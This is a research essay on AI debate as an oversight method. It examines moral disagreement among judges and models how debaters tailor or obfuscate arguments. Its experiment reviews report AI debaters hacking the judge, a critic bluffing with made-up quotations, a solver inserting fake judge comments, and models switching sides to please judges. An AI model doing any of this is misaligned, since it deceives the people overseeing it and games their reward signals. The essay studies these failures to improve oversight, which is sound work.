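1. There is one distribution of human answers to consult.
2. Departures from the right answer are errors.
3. These errors are rare or random.
4. Asking more often removes the random part.
5. Therefore the honest side can win.

All four premises are at least plausible for the caffeine review. They are harder to defend for the kidney debate, in which patient A would gain seven more years of life and patient B has waited five years longer.

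The theorem assumes that the judge's answers come from one distribution. A divided pool of raters can meet this premise if the protocol draws a new rater at random for every question, because the pool then acts as a single wavering judge. But somebody has to choose the pool. Suppose 60% of raters in one pool treat a year of waiting as worth one year of life (v = 1) and 40% treat it as worth two (v = 2), while another pool has these shares reversed. The first pool favours A by 60 to 40, and the second favours B by the same margin. The theorem applies equally well to either pool and gives no reason to prefer one.

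The proofs also assume that the oracle's answers are independent, but a judge who cares a lot about waiting time on one question will care about it on the next. If a different rater answers each step of a plan, their answers can together lead to a conclusion that none of them would accept.

People's answers can also change during questioning. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes participants who, as they reasoned, changed their minds about whether a feature of a kidney patient was relevant. One came to treat the hours a patient could work as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. In the theory, by contrast, the oracle's earlier answers do not affect the probability of each later answer.

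**The proofs assume that departures are errors.** A rater who misses a flaw in a caffeine study has made a mistake that another rater can point out. It is much less clear that either judge in the kidney case has made a mistake.

UK AISI's research agenda on human error, *Cognitive Science*, assumes that an AI's outputs have "some in-theory knowable ground truth quality". It lists moral blind spots among the causes of systematic error, along with limited attention and flawed reasoning. This makes sense for a judge who forgets that patient B is suffering too. But people disagree about what counts as a blind spot. Keswani and colleagues' scenarios listed each patient's past violent crimes and how much the patient drank before diagnosis. Some judges would call it a bias to consider these facts, and others would call it unfair to ignore them.

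The assumption also matters for the remedies. One question in the agenda is whether giving more weight to confident raters would improve alignment. It might on a factual question, if confident people are right more often, but in the kidney debate it could just give more influence to whoever feels most strongly.

In Kovařík and Carey's model, the proofs can still apply without a shared right answer if the distance from the truth is measured by each judge's own v. When both kidney judges have all the relevant facts, the debate before the first then ends with A and the debate before the second with B, and both debates count as promoting truth. Their example of choosing a restaurant is like the vacation question, because the diner's own preferences can set the distance. But another of their examples is which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial, and it isn't obvious whose preferences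 should set the distance there.

If disagreement about values counts as error, the error is neither rare nor random on the questions that debates will reach. In the kidney experiments by Boerstler and colleagues, people nearly all agreed on an easy pair of patients but split 53 to 47 on the most divisive one. Debaters gain nothing by disputing what every judge accepts, so they will concentrate on questions like the second pair. Debate saves the judge's time by narrowing to the real point of disagreement. In a value dispute, this also means that the error rate ε could be tiny when measured on ordinary moral questions, while judges are split almost in half on the questions they actually get. People in those experiments mostly repeated their own earlier answers, so much of this split is stable rather than random.

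Even a few misjudged debates can do a lot of damage in training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that have to learn the judge's standard from verdicts. In one example, cooperating debaters that face a perfectly reliable judge can expect to make fewer than nine mistakes, however long training lasts. If the judge gets an average of 100 debates wrong, they can expect to make at least 150. In other examples, each misjudged debate leads to many mistakes, and the more mistakes the debaters would make even with a perfect judge, the more each misjudged debate adds. Wrong labels do much less harm in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label for every case and its long-run error rate can approach the share of labels that are wrong. The paper's examples are designed to be difficult, so real training may go better, but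 they are a reason not to assume that rare errors do little harm.

Asking more raters about the divisive pair gives a better estimate of what share prefers each patient, but it doesn't settle who should get the kidney. The stochastic protocol handles the estimate well, because a debater who says that 53% of the pool prefers one patient can defend that claim against any challenge.

The 2023 theorem covers only plans that output the same answer more than two thirds of the time. A plan to ask one randomly chosen rater meets that condition for only one of Boerstler and colleagues' three controversial pairs, the one that split 72 to 28. A developer could instead take a majority vote among about 60 raters, which would favour the more popular patient in the pair that split 53 to 47 about 68% of the time, so the theorem would apply. But the proof does not support the developer's decision to let a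 bare majority settle the matter.

Repetition can't remove systematic errors, so Irving's model relies on asking different questions to avoid them. This could work if a judge misreads one kind of medical chart, but different questions about the same trade-off will run into the same v.

Close divisions also make arguments fragile. If Alice's case for a patient is that 53 of 100 raters prefer that patient, three misreported raters would erase the majority, and checking one of the 53 at random would have only about a 1 in 18 chance of finding one of them. Under Li and colleagues' rule, she may lose for relying on such a thin margin even if all 53 were reported correctly. Adding more arguments won't necessarily help her. Ten arguments that all rely on the importance of waiting time are not independent, because a judge who gives waiting time little weight will discount all of them.

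Perhaps Alice should lose, since there is some reason to want a protocol that refuses to endorse a conclusion three people could reverse. In prover-estimator debate, developers would even learn from her low average reward that her arguments weren't good enough. But the hospital would still have to decide which of two patients gets its one kidney.

In the kidney debate, both debaters can be honest, since one can argue for A and the other for B while saying only true things about the patients. The theorems don't establish which debater ought to win.

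The four premises are also not enough to establish the conclusion. A proof that a winning strategy exists doesn't show that training will find it. Lechner and colleagues give an example where competing debaters can answer wrongly half the time while cooperating ones make at most one mistake. Even when the verdict is correct, the winner could have argued for it in different ways. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater in the stochastic protocol can shift its probabilities slightly, within the margin the judge tolerates, and still win often enough. These shifts can carry information about something the judge was never asked to decide, and over many rounds that information can add up to a substantial amount. Debaters can likewise choose which true claims to make, how to frame them and what order to put them in.

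### Three ways to keep a right answer

Defenders of debate can reply that moral questions do have right answers, provided one says what makes them right.

A moral realist thinks that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes. On this view, at least one of the kidney judges has the wrong v, even if nobody can prove which. The realist can point out that people who approved of slavery seem to have been mistaken, not just to have had different preferences from ours. Arguments also change people's moral views, sometimes for reasons that look good on reflection. The lack of an answer key is not in itself an objection, since debate is supposed to help with questions that nobody can yet answer.

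This reply fully restores the second premise, because an honest debater is then one who argues for the true moral answer, and a judge who rejects that answer has made an error. But it makes the third premise harder to defend. If a moral question has one true answer and people are evenly split, half of them are wrong, many of them consistently. Irving's suggestion of checking people against a larger and more expert team is also less useful here, because people who disagree about morality tend to disagree about who the moral experts are. The realist must therefore also assume that human judgement usually tracks moral truth on the questions debaters will choose. The theorems don't establish this, since they show only that debate reproduces what the oracle would say.

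Another option is to define the right answer as the majority view. This is appealing for public decisions because a transplant system, for example, needs one set of rules for people who disagree, and counting everyone equally is a fair way to choose those rules. This definition also makes the premises much easier to satisfy. Once a developer has fixed the pool, there is one distribution, an error is a departure from what most of the pool thinks, and more sampling brings the estimate closer to the right answer.

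If the majority defines the right answer, 47% of people can be wrong by definition, however carefully they have thought about the question. There is also a technical problem when opinion is evenly split, because a majority vote among n raters then has a K of about 0.8√n. The number of human answers needed grows with K², and therefore in proportion to n, so the protocol saves nothing over asking everybody.

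Deciding when to count the votes is also difficult. If the right answer is what most people think after the debate, then whichever debater persuades most people is right, even if they did it through manipulation. If it is what most people thought beforehand, they can't learn anything from the debate. A more sensible version would count the views people would hold after a fair hearing, but someone would then have to define a fair hearing.

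Irving and Askell's reflective equilibrium offers an answer to that by making each judge's own fully considered view the standard. It requires no moral truth beyond what people would come to think, yet it still distinguishes being persuaded from being right. A judge who starts with a v of 2 but would settle on 1.2 after considering more cases is wrong about the kidney by their own standards. A debater helps that judge by bringing up those cases, but not by exploiting the judge's tiredness. Kovařík and Carey's results could then apply to each judge separately, with that judge's fully considered view as the truth.

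But nobody can consult a reflective view directly. Asking a judge the same question 100 times shows what the judge tends to say now, which may differ from what the judge would say after years of thought. There may not even be a single reflective view, if the order in which people consider cases affects what they conclude.

The larger problem is with the first premise. If everybody's reflective views converged, there would be a single standard, and this reply would give much the same results as the realist's. But if some disagreement remains, as Irving and Askell expected, the two kidney judges can have opposite right answers, and a debater whom both judges reward has a reason to find out which one is judging.

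## How a debater's best strategy depends on what it knows about the judge

How much a debater gains by learning who is judging depends on how well it could do without knowing. A small model with made-up numbers shows when the gain is large.

### Three arguments and two types of judge

Suppose there are two types of judge, and judges of the same type respond to arguments in the same way. Type L cares most about how many years of life a transplant adds, and type R cares most about treating the two patients fairly. The debater has to argue for patient A and has room for one main argument.

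- Argument X is that A would gain seven more years of life than B.
- Argument Y is that A is much younger, so it would be unfair for A to die having had so much less life than B.
- Argument Z is that A has a rare tissue type and may never match another kidney, whereas B probably will.

The opponent gives the same reply in every case. The last column gives the debater's chance of winning when the two types of judge are equally common and the debater doesn't know which type it faces.

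| Argument | Wins type L | Wins type R | Wins a random judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| Y | 30% | 80% | 55% |
| Z | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Z is a common-ground argument, which neither type of judge likes best but both find fairly persuasive. It is the best choice for a debater that doesn't know the judge's type. A debater that does know can use X on type L and Y on type R and win 80% of the time, which is 20 percentage points more than with Z.

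Even without information about the individual judge, a debater can sometimes do better by tailoring its argument to one type of judge than by appealing to common ground. If Z won only 50% of the time, the debater would do better with X or Y, which would win 55% of the time, even though it would lose with most judges of the other type.

The debater's best strategy also depends on the mix of judges. With Z back at 60%, X becomes the best choice for a debater that doesn't know the judge's type once more than 60% of judges are type L. If 80% are type L, X wins 70% of the time, and learning the individual judge's type adds only 10 percentage points. If a developer recruits nearly all its judges from one kind of background, the debater can usually guess a judge's type, so hiding each judge's identity would achieve less.

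A debater can often only guess the judge's type. If the two types are equally common and the guess is right with probability g, a debater who acts on it wins 30 + 50g percent of the time. This beats Z only when g is above 0.6. A hint that is right 55% of the time doesn't help on its own, but several such hints together could help a lot.

The debater may not know how common each type of judge is. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Receiver Preferences* (2021) studies a persuader who knows only the average type and prepares for the worst distribution consistent with it. In the kidney case, a debater that prepared for the worst case would choose Z, which wins 60% of the time with either type. If Z won only 50% of the time, the debater could flip a coin between X and Y, which would give it a 55% chance with either type.

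A debater might also put X and Y in the same speech and hope that each type notices the argument it likes. If this worked perfectly, the debater would win 80% of the time without knowing anything about the judge. But the speech has a word limit, and a second argument gives the opponent another target. This is dangerous if the judge follows Irving and colleagues' rule that a debater loses for a single exposed flaw. So the debater usually has to decide how much of its speech to devote to each type.

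### Which judges get the most attention

To work out the best division, suppose each judge has some leaning m towards the debater's side, and that the chance q of winning that judge follows a logistic curve:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The curve is S-shaped. It is steepest at q = 0.5 and nearly flat close to 0 and 1, and its slope at any point is q(1 − q). A small push towards the debater's side therefore raises its overall chance of winning in proportion to

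share of judges × q(1 − q)

Suppose 40% of judges are supporters, who side with the debater 95% of the time. Another 40% are opponents, who side with it 10% of the time, and the remaining 20% are undecided.

| Judge type | Share | q | Share × q(1 − q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 40% | 0.95 | 0.019 |
| Opponents | 40% | 0.10 | 0.036 |
| Undecided | 20% | 0.50 | 0.050 |

The undecided group is the smallest, but a little effort directed at it helps the debater most. Dividing up the whole speech requires one more assumption, about how quickly the returns to extra words fall. If every doubling of the words devoted to a type of judge moves its leaning by the same amount, the best division is exactly proportional to the last column, with q measured after the speeches. In a 150-word speech, the debater should then devote about 71 words to the undecided judges' concerns, 51 to the opponents'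 and 27 to the supporters'.

A debater doesn't need to do this calculation, because reinforcement learning adjusts a model in whatever direction raises its expected reward, and in this example each type's influence on that direction already equals its share times q(1 − q). The same pattern may appear in Carro and colleagues' experiments on people, where judges who started out less confident benefited more from debate.

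The rule holds only for small changes in m. An argument that raised m by a full point would gain the debater 4.6 percentage points overall if it worked on the undecided judges, but 5.3 if it worked on the opposed judges, because there are twice as many opposed judges and the curve gets steeper as their m rises. An extremely persuasive debater might therefore concentrate on the judges who most disagree with it.

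A q of 0.5 could also come from a group split between firm supporters and firm opponents. No argument would change their minds, so the debater would waste the 71 words.

### What election theory adds

Economists developed most of these ideas to explain how political parties compete for votes. The ideas also apply to debate because, as *Persuasion with Ambiguous Receiver Preferences* notes, one listener of unknown type is equivalent to a crowd of mixed types hearing the same public message. A debater facing a judge chosen at random from a pool is therefore in the same position as a candidate who gives one speech to the whole pool and wants as many votes as possible.

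Lindbeck and Weibull (1987), in *Balanced-budget redistribution as the outcome of political competition*, modelled two parties that promise to tax some groups and give the money to others. Each voter cares about income and other things, such as ideology or the candidates' personalities. The parties know how voters value income but can only estimate the rest, so they can predict each vote only as a probability. This approach is called probabilistic voting. In one version of the model, the probabilities follow the logistic curve above.

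Both parties end up favouring the groups with the weakest party loyalties, whom Lindbeck and Weibull call marginal or swing voters. If poor voters lean towards one party and rich voters towards the other, middle earners can gain so much from the competition that they finish with the highest incomes.

Real campaigns seem to follow this logic closely. In *How the Electoral College Influences Campaigns and Policy*, Strömberg (2008) used a probabilistic-voting model to calculate how US presidential candidates should divide their visits among the states. The results had a correlation of 0.9 with the candidates' actual visits in both 2000 and 2004. According to *Advertising Competition in Presidential Elections*, candidates direct most of their advertising, visits and money at a minority of voters in close states. Campaigns use polls to find out who is undecided, and a debater trained on thousands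 of verdicts could learn much the same thing about its judges.

The best strategy also depends on what counts as winning. In *Election Goals and the Allocation of Campaign Resources*, Snyder (1989) compared parties that maximise their expected number of seats with parties that maximise their chance of a majority, and found that the two goals can lead to qualitatively different behaviour. Developers who use a panel of judges can likewise reward a debater for its share of the votes or only for winning the majority.

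If two judges on a panel of three favour the debater's side 80% of the time and the third favours it 20% of the time, q(1 − q) is 0.16 for all three, so a debater rewarded for each vote has no reason to prefer one judge over another. But a debater rewarded only for winning the majority gains from changing a judge's vote only when the other two split. They split 68% of the time for each friendly judge and 32% of the time for the hostile one, so effort spent on a friendly judge is worth about twice as much. Lindbeck and Weibull found the same tendency in large electorates, where two parties that want to win, and not just to collect votes, both shift their promises towards supporters of the more popular party.

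A majority rule on a panel might therefore make debaters pay even less attention to judges with minority views. But it also removes the reward for arguments that win only an occasional vote. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, where the reward was the share of eight votes, the critic learned to nitpick the wording of maths problems, such as by asking whether the numbers should be real or complex. This sometimes won it some votes but rarely a majority.

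### When both debaters tailor

So far the opponent's reply has stayed fixed, which makes tailoring look more profitable than it would be against an opponent that tailors too. In the kidney example, moving from Z to the tailored argument raises the debater's chance from 60% to 80%, so its odds of winning go from 1.5 to 1 up to 4 to 1. Suppose the opponent can shift the odds by the same factor in the other direction. The debater's chance of winning is then:

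| | Opponent stays general | Opponent tailors |
|---|---|---|
| Debater uses Z | 60% | 36% |
| Debater tailors | 80% | 60% |

The debater should tailor its arguments to the judge whether or not the opponent does, and the same is true for the opponent. If both do, the debater's chance of winning returns to 60%, the same as if neither did, but whichever side stopped alone would be more likely to lose.

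The judge can be worse off as a result, but the debaters can't both be, since one's loss is the other's gain. A type L judge now hears about the seven extra years but never learns that A has a rare tissue type and may not match another kidney, which both types would have wanted to know. The opponent won't mention the tissue type because it helps A, and can't refute argument X because it is true.

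Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a debate protocol as successful if every equilibrium of the game leads to correct answers on almost all questions. In an equilibrium, neither debater can do better by changing only its own strategy. The only equilibrium in this table is for both debaters to tailor, whichever patient ought to get the kidney.

Lindbeck and Weibull's parties cancel each other out in a similar way. In equilibrium they make identical promises, and each can expect as many votes as if neither had promised anything. A party that expected fewer could recover by copying the other's promises. Debaters defending opposite answers can't copy each other's arguments, but they can give each type of judge the same attention. With equally good material, they would leave the supporters at 95%, the opponents at 10% and the undecided at 50%, so the verdict would depend mostly on which judge the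 developer drew.

The two debaters may not have equally good material for tailoring their arguments to the judge. It is probably much easier to persuade a judge who cares about years of life to choose A than to choose B. If the opponent's tailoring could only halve the debater's odds, the debater would win 67% of the time when both tailored their arguments, which is more often than if neither did.

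Either way, each debater has a reason to keep learning about the judge. *Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* shows that each player benefits from knowing more when one side's gain is the other's loss. In some other games, players do better by staying ignorant, because others would react to what they know. If the opponent already knows the judge's type, a debater that doesn't is limited to 36%, the top right entry in the table.

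Very precise knowledge of the judges can make the contest unstable. Suppose three judges vote, and each sides with whichever debater spends more words on that judge's main concern. Each debater has 90 words. A split of 30, 30 and 30 loses to 45, 45 and 0, which loses to 50, 0 and 40, which loses to 0, 45 and 45, and so on without end. Lindbeck and Weibull give a similar example with taxes and transfers, and show that enough uncertainty about the voters can restore a stable outcome. Debaters who knew their judges perfectly might keep changing their emphasis during training for reasons unrelated to the merits.

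*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic result. In its model, debaters face no penalty for what they say and care only about persuading the judge, who is free to ignore them. When both persuade optimally, they reach what economists call a babbling equilibrium, in which the transcript contains no information about the right answer and the judge does exactly as well as with no debate.

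Debates about facts don't seem to be that bad, since people's accuracy rose by 16 points in Carro and colleagues' experiments. One reason may be that a false factual claim is hard to defend when an opponent can expose it. Another may be that those debaters weren't trained to win and didn't know what their judges already believed. A dispute about how much waiting time should count contains fewer claims that anyone can expose as false, so it is probably closer to the babbling model, though no experiment has shown how close.

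### Confusing the judge

If a judge's verdicts vary unpredictably, knowing the judge doesn't help a debater. But the debater may be able to make the verdicts more or less random.

Suppose a side has a 20% chance of winning. It then makes the debate so confusing that half of all verdicts become coin flips. It wins 20% of the verdicts in the first half and 50% in the second, so its overall chance is 35%. In general, if confusion turns a fraction c of verdicts into coin flips, the chance of winning changes from q to

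(1 − c) × q + c × ½

Confusing the judge helps whichever side is losing. If it moves each side's chance of winning halfway to 50%, the weaker side rises from 20% to 35%, the favourite falls from 80% to 65%, and an evenly matched debater gains nothing. To make the same gain by persuasion, the weaker side would need an argument that more than doubled its odds. Long digressions, unfamiliar terms and many small technical claims might be easier to produce than such an argument. The obfuscated arguments that worry Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in which nobody can find the false step, could have a similar effect.

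On a factual question, the side with a 20% chance of winning is usually wrong if the judge is competent, so confusion tends to help the wrong answer. In a value dispute, the losing side may just be the one this judge disfavours. A debater with a reasonable case for patient B could still do best by muddling the debate in front of a type L judge.

Knowing the judge's type is therefore useful even to a debater with no tailored arguments. In the earlier pool of supporters, opponents and undecided judges, the debater wins 52% of the time. If it confuses every judge, its win rate falls to 51%. If it can recognise the opponents and confuse only them, its win rate with them rises from 10% to 30%, which raises its overall rate to 60%.

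Taking several votes on the same debate doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to confuse the judge. If the reward is the average of the votes, the weaker debater still receives 0.35 on average by causing confusion, instead of 0.20. If the reward goes to the majority of nine independent votes, confusion raises its chance of winning from about 2% to about 17%. With a much larger panel, the weaker debater would almost never win, with or without confusion.

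A confused judge is also harder to learn from. When half the verdicts are coin flips, the average difference in reward between a good argument and a bad one is half as large. Kenton and colleagues may have seen something like this when they rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. Their model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it was slow to learn how to convince the judge. They suggest the judge may have been too noisy or too stubborn.

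### Evidence that debaters can profit from a judge's weaknesses

Liu and colleagues' detective debates come close to the model's simplest case, because the researchers rewrote one side's speeches and left the opponent's unchanged. The opponent could not point out the jargon or the fallacy, so the shift of 8.6 percentage points may overstate what such tricks would achieve in a live debate.

The estimate comes from 68 debates and is fairly imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. The researchers tested anchoring, which exploits people's attachment to the first thing they hear, as well as padding, jargon and fallacies. The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. The study is better evidence that this kind of rhetoric works in general than that any one trick works.

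On the logistic curve, a push that moves an evenly divided judge by 8.6 points would move a judge who already favours that side 95% of the time by only 1.4 points. Some types of judge may also be easier to sway than others, which the average would not show. Because each participant judged only one debate, the result is consistent with a modest effect on everyone, but also with about one judge in twelve being easy to sway and the rest being immune. A debater would benefit from knowing which was true and, in the second case, which judges were easy to sway.

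The 30% of judges who correctly identified the rewritten side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Spotting a trick may help people resist it, or people may look harder for tricks on the side they already disbelieve. Speaking order had a larger effect than the rhetoric. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second.

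Liu and colleagues told their models which tricks to use. Kenton and colleagues' experiments show more about what debaters learn on their own, because the reward ultimately mattered more than the instructions. The critic's original instructions were to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded and behaved just like a critic instructed to attack. If tailoring arguments to the judge won debates, training would probably override an instruction not to do it in the same way.

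The same AI model judged all these debates, and the researchers kept it unchanged throughout training. In terms of the kidney example, the debaters always knew the judge's type. They also had good reason to study the judge, because a debater can use the same weakness on every question. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size, a model rewarded for correct answers lost much of its advantage on new problems, while a model rewarded by the judge lost less. Their explanation is that the judge makes similar mistakes on all kinds of problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

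The researchers conclude that debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge by default unless developers restrict them. The word limit they put on the critic also stopped it from explaining subtle errors properly. Even with a limit, the critic began to bluff when the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length. It made up quotations from the solution and claimed that the solver had misread the question, which easily fooled the judge.

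The same experiments also provide good evidence for debate. A model trained without a critic learned to insert comments pretending to come from the judge, and less than a third of the way through training it was doing so in about 90% of its answers. A model trained with a critic didn't develop this behaviour. Its best accuracy was 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the answer key. Letting the solver reply to the critic made up for much of the damage from weakening the judge. An equally skilled opponent seems to limit exploitation, as the cancelling in the table suggests, but only after the developers have balanced the game.

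Both studies used questions with known answers. Liu and colleagues' main measure compares verdicts on the rewritten and original debates, so it doesn't require knowing who committed the crime and could also be used on the kidney debate. Kenton and colleagues detected judge hacking by comparing verdicts with the known answers. On value judgements, they would have seen the reward rise without knowing whether the arguments were getting better. They warn that a judge may also find it substantially harder to tell sound reasoning from flattery on such questions.

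Neither study measured how much a debater gains from information about an individual human judge. Liu and colleagues used the same rewrites on everyone and expect personalised ones to offer more opportunity for manipulation.

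## Tailoring arguments to a judge's values

In the kidney model, a debater that learned the judge's type could raise its chance of winning from 60% to 80%. Those numbers were made up, and few experiments on AI debate test how strongly real judges respond to arguments chosen for them. Most of the evidence comes from research on political persuasion, where concern about messages aimed at individual voters long predates AI debate.

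Tailoring means choosing a side, a reason or a framing because of what the debater expects this judge to accept.

### Four ways to tailor

Suppose the judge in the kidney debate treats a year of waiting as worth two years of life, cares a lot about fairness, and finds it demeaning to rank patients by how useful they are. Suppose also that patient A could work full time after the transplant and patient B could not. A debater that knows the judge's values can exploit them in four ways.

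1. It can pick the side that the judge already favours. This judge scores B at 20 and A at 17, so a debater with a free choice should argue for B.
2. It can pick which true reasons to give. If the rules assign it to A, it can stress that A is much younger and has had far less life than B, and say little about the seven extra years.
3. It can recast a reason in the judge's moral vocabulary. "A would gain 15 years and B eight" is a point about benefit. "Without this kidney, bad luck takes 15 years from A and eight from B" uses the same numbers to make a point about fairness.
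4. It can leave out what would put the judge off. A's ability to work might win over some judges, but it would probably annoy this one, so the debater doesn't mention it.

The first option exists only if debaters may choose their answers. Experiments that assign the sides leave the other three.

Picking the judge's side closely resembles sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell people what they want to hear. But the other forms of tailoring can work against the judge's opinion. The debater assigned to A, for example, uses the judge's concern for fairness to argue for the patient the judge would have turned down.

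Tailoring doesn't require lying either, since everything the debater says in this example could be true. The part closest to lying is the choice of which side to argue. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) adopts the view that a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, even if it happens to be true. By that definition, a model that thinks A should get the kidney but tells this judge that B should is lying. This assumes that models have beliefs and that the judge takes the debater to be giving its own opinion, which a judge who knows that debaters argue to win may not do.

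### Debaters pick the judge's side

Carro, Mester and their colleagues ran the most direct test of whether AI debaters tailor their arguments to a judge's values. They began with 300 questions that have no answer key: 200 moral scenarios from one existing collection, 50 dilemmas from another, and 50 contentious questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Four models, all since superseded (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash), answered each question five times, and the researchers treated each model's most common answer as its prior view. They then reworded the questions and dropped any question that even one model answered inconsistently, which left 145.

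For these questions, the researchers wrote descriptions of judges who would probably disagree with the model's prior view. When a model put doing one's duty ahead of retribution, for example, they described the judge as a vindictive person inclined towards vigilante justice. In the prompt, they told the model that its goal was to convince the judge and win, and asked which of two positions it wanted to defend. For comparison, they asked the same thing without describing a judge.

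All four models rarely departed from their prior view without the description, but switched sides far more often when they had it (p < 0.0001 in both debate and consultancy). Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more in consultancy, where they faced no opponent, but the two OpenAI models switched more in debate. So the prospect of an opponent doesn't reliably stop a model from switching.

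The prompt had told the models to win, so they were following instructions. That makes the result less alarming as evidence about their character, but it is still relevant to debate, because training on verdicts also rewards winning.

Many of the 145 questions have clear answers. One asks whether a court judge should take a large bribe to let a guilty defendant go, and another whether a personal trainer should claim certifications they don't have. The study kept only questions on which every model had a settled answer, which probably removed many of the hardest ones. It is therefore better evidence of whether debaters will abandon a settled view than of what they would do in a case like the kidney debate, where they might not have one.

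The more serious limitation is that the judge described to the debaters didn't decide the debates. Claude 3.5 Haiku decided them all, and it was told to be analytical and objective, with no persona to play. When a debater switched sides to please a vindictive judge, the model reading its speeches had not been told to be vindictive. The study therefore shows that debaters tailor their choice of side to the judge, but not that this wins debates. Carro and colleagues list the effect on win rates as an open question.

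In their data, Haiku heard each question debated many times by different models. On average, it gave its more common verdict 84.5% of the time when the debaters spoke simultaneously and 85.9% when they took turns. These figures suggest that a debater that knew which verdict Haiku usually gave, and could choose that side, would have won about 85% of its debates. The people in Boerstler and colleagues' second kidney study were about as consistent on controversial pairs.

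In both debate and consultancy, the models won more often when they defended their prior view than when they argued against it, which seems to point the other way. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If they are right, a debater that abandons its own view to suit the judge will argue less well.

But the judge may already have agreed with the debaters. Haiku's verdicts depended much more on the question than on who was arguing, which the researchers attribute partly to Haiku's prior beliefs, though they didn't measure them. If Haiku tended to share the debaters' views, as a model trained in a similar way might, a debater defending its own view was usually defending Haiku's too. In that case, the result is evidence that debaters do better when they argue for what the judge already thinks.

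A further test fits either explanation. GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments by the same model on the same question, without being told which side the model had originally favoured. It rated the arguments against the model's prior view as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments. Alternatively, making a respectable case for the less popular side of a question may take more evidence.

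Carro and colleagues' experiments with 507 people, published in 2026, have the opposite limitation to the earlier study, which informed its debaters but used an imaginary judge. The researchers used real judges and recorded their beliefs beforehand, but didn't share those beliefs with the debaters.

### Speaking the judge's moral language

Psychologists have studied the third form of tailoring under the name of moral reframing. Its proponents argue that people usually defend a policy with reasons drawn from their own values, which do little for listeners who hold different ones. In six early studies, on issues including same-sex marriage, universal health care and military spending, political arguments were typically more effective when they appealed to the values of the other side. Conservative Americans, for instance, became more supportive of same-sex marriage after reading that same-sex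 couples are proud and patriotic Americans, but not after reading a message based on fairness. (The patriotic message also appeals to group identity, which may account for some of its effect.)

Later tests have been less encouraging. *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* (Wolsko et al., 2016) studied environmental appeals framed around conservative values. *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism* (Voit, Twardawski and Fischer, 2026) repeated the work with a preregistered plan. In both of its studies, the conservative framing failed to bridge the divide between liberals and conservatives in environmental attitudes and intentions.

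A debater only needs to persuade its own judge, not to narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives. If the conservative framing had moved both groups equally, the gap would have stayed the same, but a debater would still have gained by using that framing. It would have had no reason to find out who was judging, though, because the same message would have worked on both groups.

A similar pattern seems to hold for climate messages in general. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of the messages shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and their effects varied little between the parties.

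One reason may be that advocates guess people's values wrongly. Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (*Red, blue, and morally alike*, 2026) ran three experiments with 3,455 people, tailoring climate messages to each person's actual top moral value rather than one inferred from their politics. That value was care and compassion for most liberals and for most conservatives. Messages that matched a person's top value modestly increased concern about climate change and support for climate policies. Messages based on a wrong guess backfired among moderates and conservatives.

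Knowing a judge's type helps a debater less when most judges are of the same type. Reinero and colleagues' participants come close to this, since an argument from compassion would suit most of them. A debater that tailored its arguments by assuming every conservative cared most about purity would do worse than one that didn't tailor them.

### Messages written from personal data

Language models make it easy to write a different message for every reader. In most experiments on this, researchers give a model facts about a person, such as age, education and party, and ask it to change that person's mind on a political issue.

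*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) compared three kinds of messages written by GPT-4: some used true information about the reader, some used false information, and some used none. For the last kind, GPT-4 just had to write the best message it could. The table gives the rise in support for each position, in percentage points, compared with people who saw no such message.

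| Issue | False facts | True facts | General message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 4.2 | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 1.0 | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 3.1 | 4.8 | 6.2 |

On NATO, the correctly tailored message did much better than the wrongly tailored one, but still worse than the general message. On average, the difference between true facts and no facts was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that tailoring hurts. But if we take the averages at face value, a persuader whose guesses about readers are right with probability g gains 3.1 + 1.7g points. Even when every guess is right, that is only 4.8 points, compared with 6.2 for the general message. Each additional fact given to GPT-4 added 0.13 points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

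Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The best case for a policy may depend little on the reader. GPT-4 may be wrong about what particular groups believe. Or it may know the typical view of a group such as Democrats but write as if they all held it, producing messages that individual Democrats find stereotyped. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agree with their critics that the result doesn't rule out effective personalised persuasion by AI.

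*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with more kinds of message. In two experiments, with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans, GPT-4 argued about immigration or teachers' political views in the classroom. Each participant got a general message, a message tailored to their background and opinions, a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued directly, or a six-turn "motivational interview" that drew out the participant's own reasons to change. Most of these approaches moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Tailoring made no clear difference, although the experiments were large enough to detect a gap of about 2 points.

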